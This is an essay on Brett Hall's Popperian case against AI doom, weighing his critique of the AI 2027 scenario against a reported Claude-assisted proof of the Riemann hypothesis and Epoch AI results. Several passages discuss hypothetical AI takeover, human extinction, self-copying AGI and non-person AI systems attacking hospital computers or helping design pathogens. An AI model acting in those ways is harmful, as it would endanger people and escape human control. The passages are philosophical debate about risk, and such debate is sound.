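The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI system. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that he released it as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer. The Lean community then verified it.

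In the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the work to the right starting point, but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Deutsch never said that the machine had to work alone, and adding that condition now would be an ad hoc change to save his claim. By his own test, he was wrong about what these programs could do in mathematics. "I see no creativity" therefore no longer adequately answers Hall's question, though the proof doesn't make Claude a person in Deutsch's sense, because a universal explainer has to be able to create explanations of every kind.

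## Hall's present work and the case against AI doom

By November 2025 Hall was calling himself "a technical advisor and content creator" in the biography in his notes on Audible. He also lists himself there as an ambassador for the Conjecture Institute, which promotes the ideas of Popper and Deutsch, and as a board member of the National Progress Alliance, a nonprofit led by the philosopher Peter Boghossian. He interviews people on the Conjecture Institute's podcast. Hall rejected the label "philosopher" in a 2022 interview.

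He got to know Boghossian through a disagreement. In 2024 Boghossian made a video that dealt partly with Hall's claim that "anyone can understand anything", and Hall replied in three episodes. They later spent several days in Florida with other guests, discussing such claims in a format where people stand on a line to show how strongly they agree.

Some of Hall's audiences know nothing about Deutsch. In Auckland in 2024 he opened the Naturalistic Decision Making Association's three-day conference on making good decisions under pressure. In his notes for ToKCast, he describes listeners from armed forces, defence organisations, business and universities. In December 2025 he released "OK Doomer!", a half-hour talk he had given to trainee surgeons in Sydney who were learning how AI was affecting their field. He had a friendlier audience at RatFest 2025, a conference for critical rationalists.

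### The Farthest Reaches

Hall's free ebook *The Farthest Reaches* (2025) began as four podcast episodes. He then expanded it into an audiobook of more than four hours, with new chapters on evolutionary psychology and individuality. In it he explores the consequences of one idea, that every person is a universal explainer, for about fifteen subjects, including schooling, mental illness and free speech.

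In his replies to Boghossian, Hall had already defended that idea with Deutsch's argument from universal computers. He said that denying it meant appealing to the supernatural, since a thought forever beyond human brains would have to come from something no computer could simulate. One view he criticized was Richard Dawkins's "Middle World", the idea that brains evolved to cope with medium-sized objects at moderate speeds and so struggle with atoms and galaxies. Hall thinks this explains why physics feels strange at first but doesn't show that people can't learn it.

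The book's conclusions about society depend on the same step. If people differ in what they know and care about but not in what their brains could ever compute, an IQ score can't measure a permanent limit on anyone's understanding. A culture is then a body of ideas that newcomers can learn and natives can abandon. The audiobook spends an hour on immigration, ethnicity and multiculturalism and twelve minutes on AI.

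The computing argument isn't enough to prove the book's claim. A universal computer can run any program somebody gives it, but it can't necessarily find that program itself. The definition of universality also sets no time limit, so a pupil who would need two hundred years to master quantum theory counts as universal even though she couldn't do it in her lifetime. Hall can answer that nobody has shown any healthy person to be that slow, and that lack of interest explains most failures. But that is a guess about people, and the theory of computation can't settle it.

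### The argument about AI

Hall's longest treatment of AI doom is a five-episode series from 2025 on *AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. *AI 2027* describes AI companies using their systems to automate AI research, which accelerates progress and leads to superintelligent machines by the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, humans go extinct. Hall condensed his objections for RatFest and released an extended version that October as "AI and Philosophy of Science".

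Hall argues that today's AI systems aren't people because they don't create explanations, and that making them bigger won't turn them into people. Somebody would first have to discover how people create explanations. Nobody can predict discoveries, so he considers a forecast that puts superintelligence in a particular year to be prophecy. If somebody does build an AGI, he argues, it will be a person whom others can reason with and who will be no more dangerous than people already are.

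In the notes reproduced by Metacast's *AI and Philosophy of Science* (2025), Hall traces the mistake to a shared assumption that AI will "create" knowledge through some version of Bayesian reasoning. He finds this assumption in *AI 2027*, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom and in Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but equally in the accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. He complains that almost nobody in the field thinks the philosophy of science is relevant.

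Hall presented the talk as a supplement to his 2025 interview on Doom Debates, a show hosted by Liron Shapira, who shares much of Yudkowsky's fear. The two camps disagree about what makes a mind powerful. Yudkowsky's side thinks it is the ability to steer events towards a goal. They argue that a chess program beats every human without explaining anything about chess, so a program equally good at steering the world would be dangerous whether or not it understood anything in Hall's sense. Hall's side argues that the world is unlike chess because its problems and even its rules keep changing as people learn. A person losing to a chess program, for example, can unplug the machine. Coping with such opponents takes new explanations, and on this view a system that could produce them without limit would be a person.

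Much therefore depends on how far a machine can get before it needs an explanation nobody has given it. That is partly an empirical question, and the evidence has changed since the interview.

### What the machines have created

Hall's complaint about Bayesianism concerns what researchers believe, but a false belief about a machine needn't stop it from working. Evolution produced human beings without any theory of knowledge. Hall himself strengthens this objection in an episode called "Deep learning is not 'inductive'". If Popper was right, neither people nor computers have ever learned anything by induction, so whatever a language model has learned, it learned some other way. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers to reduce the model's errors. Einstein didn't work that way, but a Popperian can hardly dismiss the process as induction.

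In January 2026 Hall returned to the subject with an 83-minute episode on "The Bayesian Attention Trilogy", three papers that describe part of a language model's machinery as carrying out Bayesian updating. If this is correct, it would explain how a model chooses among possibilities it already represents, but Hall's point that updating doesn't invent new possibilities would still hold. It wouldn't explain how the model came to represent those possibilities during training, or whether any of them were new.

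Shapira pressed Deutsch on this point in May 2026, under the heading "Is It New Knowledge?" Six months later, according to Yates, Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and the Lean community verified it. Hall's talks and his *AI 2027* series came out about a year before the proof, so they don't answer it, but it is easy to guess how a defender might respond.

One answer is that Alpöge steered Claude to the right starting point. This matters for a test Hall discussed at RatFest. In September 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked Deutsch whether a future model would convince him if it solved quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch thought it would. Claude's proof probably fails that test, since a human set the direction. But the test is for being a person, and Claude could fail it and still have created the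 proof, just as a doctoral student can create the solution to a problem her supervisor gave her.

Another answer is that Lean could check Claude's attempts perfectly, so perhaps Claude only had to keep guessing until something passed. This is true but incomplete, and it also fairly describes Popper's own account of how knowledge grows. Blind guesses could not have found a proof that long, so the guesses must have been good.

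So "AI systems don't create explanations" should be weakened to "AI systems can't yet create explanations of every kind", which has decent support. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI reported that two models achieved only 15% and 2% of the gain from a training method invented by people. This result is directly relevant to *AI 2027*, whose scenario depends on AI systems first becoming good at AI research.

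Epoch AI's result is harder to reconcile with Hall's view that being a person is all or nothing. It would be strange for a system with no creativity to achieve even a small part of the human gain, unless it only recombined tricks that people had already published, which it may have done. Hall has considered the rival view that minds lie on a continuum. According to his notes, he began a series in February 2026 on the biologist Michael Levin, who extends that continuum far below animals with brains. The first part is called "Categories and Continuums". In the third, Hall disputes Levin's claim that sorting algorithms, the textbook procedures for putting a list in order, show unusual behaviour that nobody had looked for.

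Hall may well be right about sorting algorithms. But a sharp distinction between people and everything else doesn't determine how much a system that isn't a person can do.

### Is AI 2027 a prophecy?

Hall's charge of prophecy covers two claims, that one knows what people will discover and that the outcome is inevitable. *AI 2027* is more vulnerable on the first. It can't describe the breakthroughs its imaginary researchers make, because describing them would require having already made them. It can only assume that breakthroughs keep arriving at a certain rate, and Hall's saucepan example should make anyone suspicious of that sort of trend.

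*AI 2027* has a good defence against the charge of inevitability. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, one of its five authors, says they wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. He says vague statements are more likely to be true, but there is value in specific hypotheses "even if a particular one is unlikely". Popper argued for the same trade-off. A theory that tells us more about the world rules out more, so it is less probable, and he thought scientists should prefer it for that reason. Whatever else is wrong with *AI 2027*, a scenario with specific dates that events can contradict is closer to what Popper asked for than a warning that AI might be dangerous someday.

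In the last part of his series, Hall looked at how a 2021 essay by Kokotajlo, which described the five years up to 2026, had fared. This is the right way to criticise a forecaster, but it treats the forecasts as guesses that can do better or worse, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they are prophecy from the start.

A bigger difficulty is that if nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, nobody can say that the missing idea about creativity is far away. The argument from unpredictability supports "not in our lifetimes" no more than it supports "by the end of 2027". In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, gave a speech dismissing the prospect of power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about it in the newspaper and soon afterwards thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

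Hall could accept this and say that he never promised a date. He would then have an argument against confidence in doom, and a good one against anyone certain of extinction. But it wouldn't count against the more modest position that AGI might arrive soon, that it might go badly, and that some precautions are worth taking. People take precautions against events they can't date, and Popper's advice to expose a plan to criticism before acting on it applies to building AGI as much as to holding back. Hall's reason for not worrying therefore has to be the claim that an AGI would be a person.

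### Persons, and things that aren't

That claim also comes from Deutsch. The host of Audible's *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* was puzzled by his view that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans, and asked whether faster AIs could outcompete people and whether augmented humans would keep up. In Deutsch's theory, an AGI's only built-in advantages are speed and memory, which people can add to themselves, so there is no unbridgeable gap between humans and AGIs.

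Hall also makes a moral argument. In 2026 he devoted "Objective Morality II" to a rule he takes from Deutsch: "Do not destroy the means of error correction." Other people are among the best means of error correction because they notice mistakes we can't see ourselves. An AGI that understood this would have a reason to keep humanity around and to value people's freedom to disagree.

Humans have always had the same reason to keep their critics, yet many intelligent people, including some who ran countries, have silenced or killed theirs. So "no greater risk than humans" is less reassuring than it sounds, especially when applied to a person who could copy himself ten thousand times over a weekend. The copies could also criticize one another, which weakens the case for keeping the rest of us. Human brains may one day get the same extra speed and memory, but for now extending a brain is much harder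 than copying a program.

The strongest objection to Hall's case draws on his own philosophy. In "Variations on a Conjecture" he discusses two known ways of creating knowledge, human explanation and evolution by natural selection. Evolution has no purposes or understanding, yet it produced the smallpox virus, which killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century alone. So by Hall's account a process that isn't a person can create new knowledge, and that knowledge can be lethal. An AI system likewise wouldn't need to be a universal explainer to search for weaknesses in hospital computers or help somebody design a pathogen.

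Hall's optimism suggests the reply that people eventually understood smallpox and eradicated it, because explanations can reach further than anything evolution produces. But the vaccine came after thousands of years of deaths, and being able to solve a problem eventually doesn't help if the problem does its damage quickly. The RatFest talk has chapters on Bostrom, Yudkowsky, prophecy and the accelerationists, but none on dangerous systems that aren't people. His listeners most need an argument from him about those systems, particularly listeners like the trainee surgeons, who will work with them throughout their careers.

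### How readers and critics have responded

One reader who had feared superintelligence for about a decade changed his mind because of Deutsch, and later came across Hall's episodes on *AI 2027*. He found them so clear that he borrowed many of their examples for his own essay. This is praise for Hall's teaching more than evidence that he changes minds.

The same reader, though an admirer of Hall, disagreed with him for attributing cynical motives to *AI 2027*'s authors. He accepted Hall's point about incentives, since the policies *AI 2027* led them towards, such as slowing AI down, can protect big companies from new competitors. But he had once sincerely held their views himself, and thought it unfair to assume they were insincere. He was right. Kokotajlo had been prepared to lose his equity in OpenAI rather than promise not to criticise the company, which suggests he wasn't trying to serve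 its interests. Hall himself had told teachers four years earlier to keep criticism of ideas separate from criticism of people.

Published criticism of Hall from other Popperians is harder to find. He has answered outsiders at length, including Boghossian and a Substack writer critical of Popper and Deutsch. But people who accept that nobody can predict discoveries are best placed to spot a gap between that claim and the conclusion that there is little to fear from AI, and most of them seem to accept the conclusion too.
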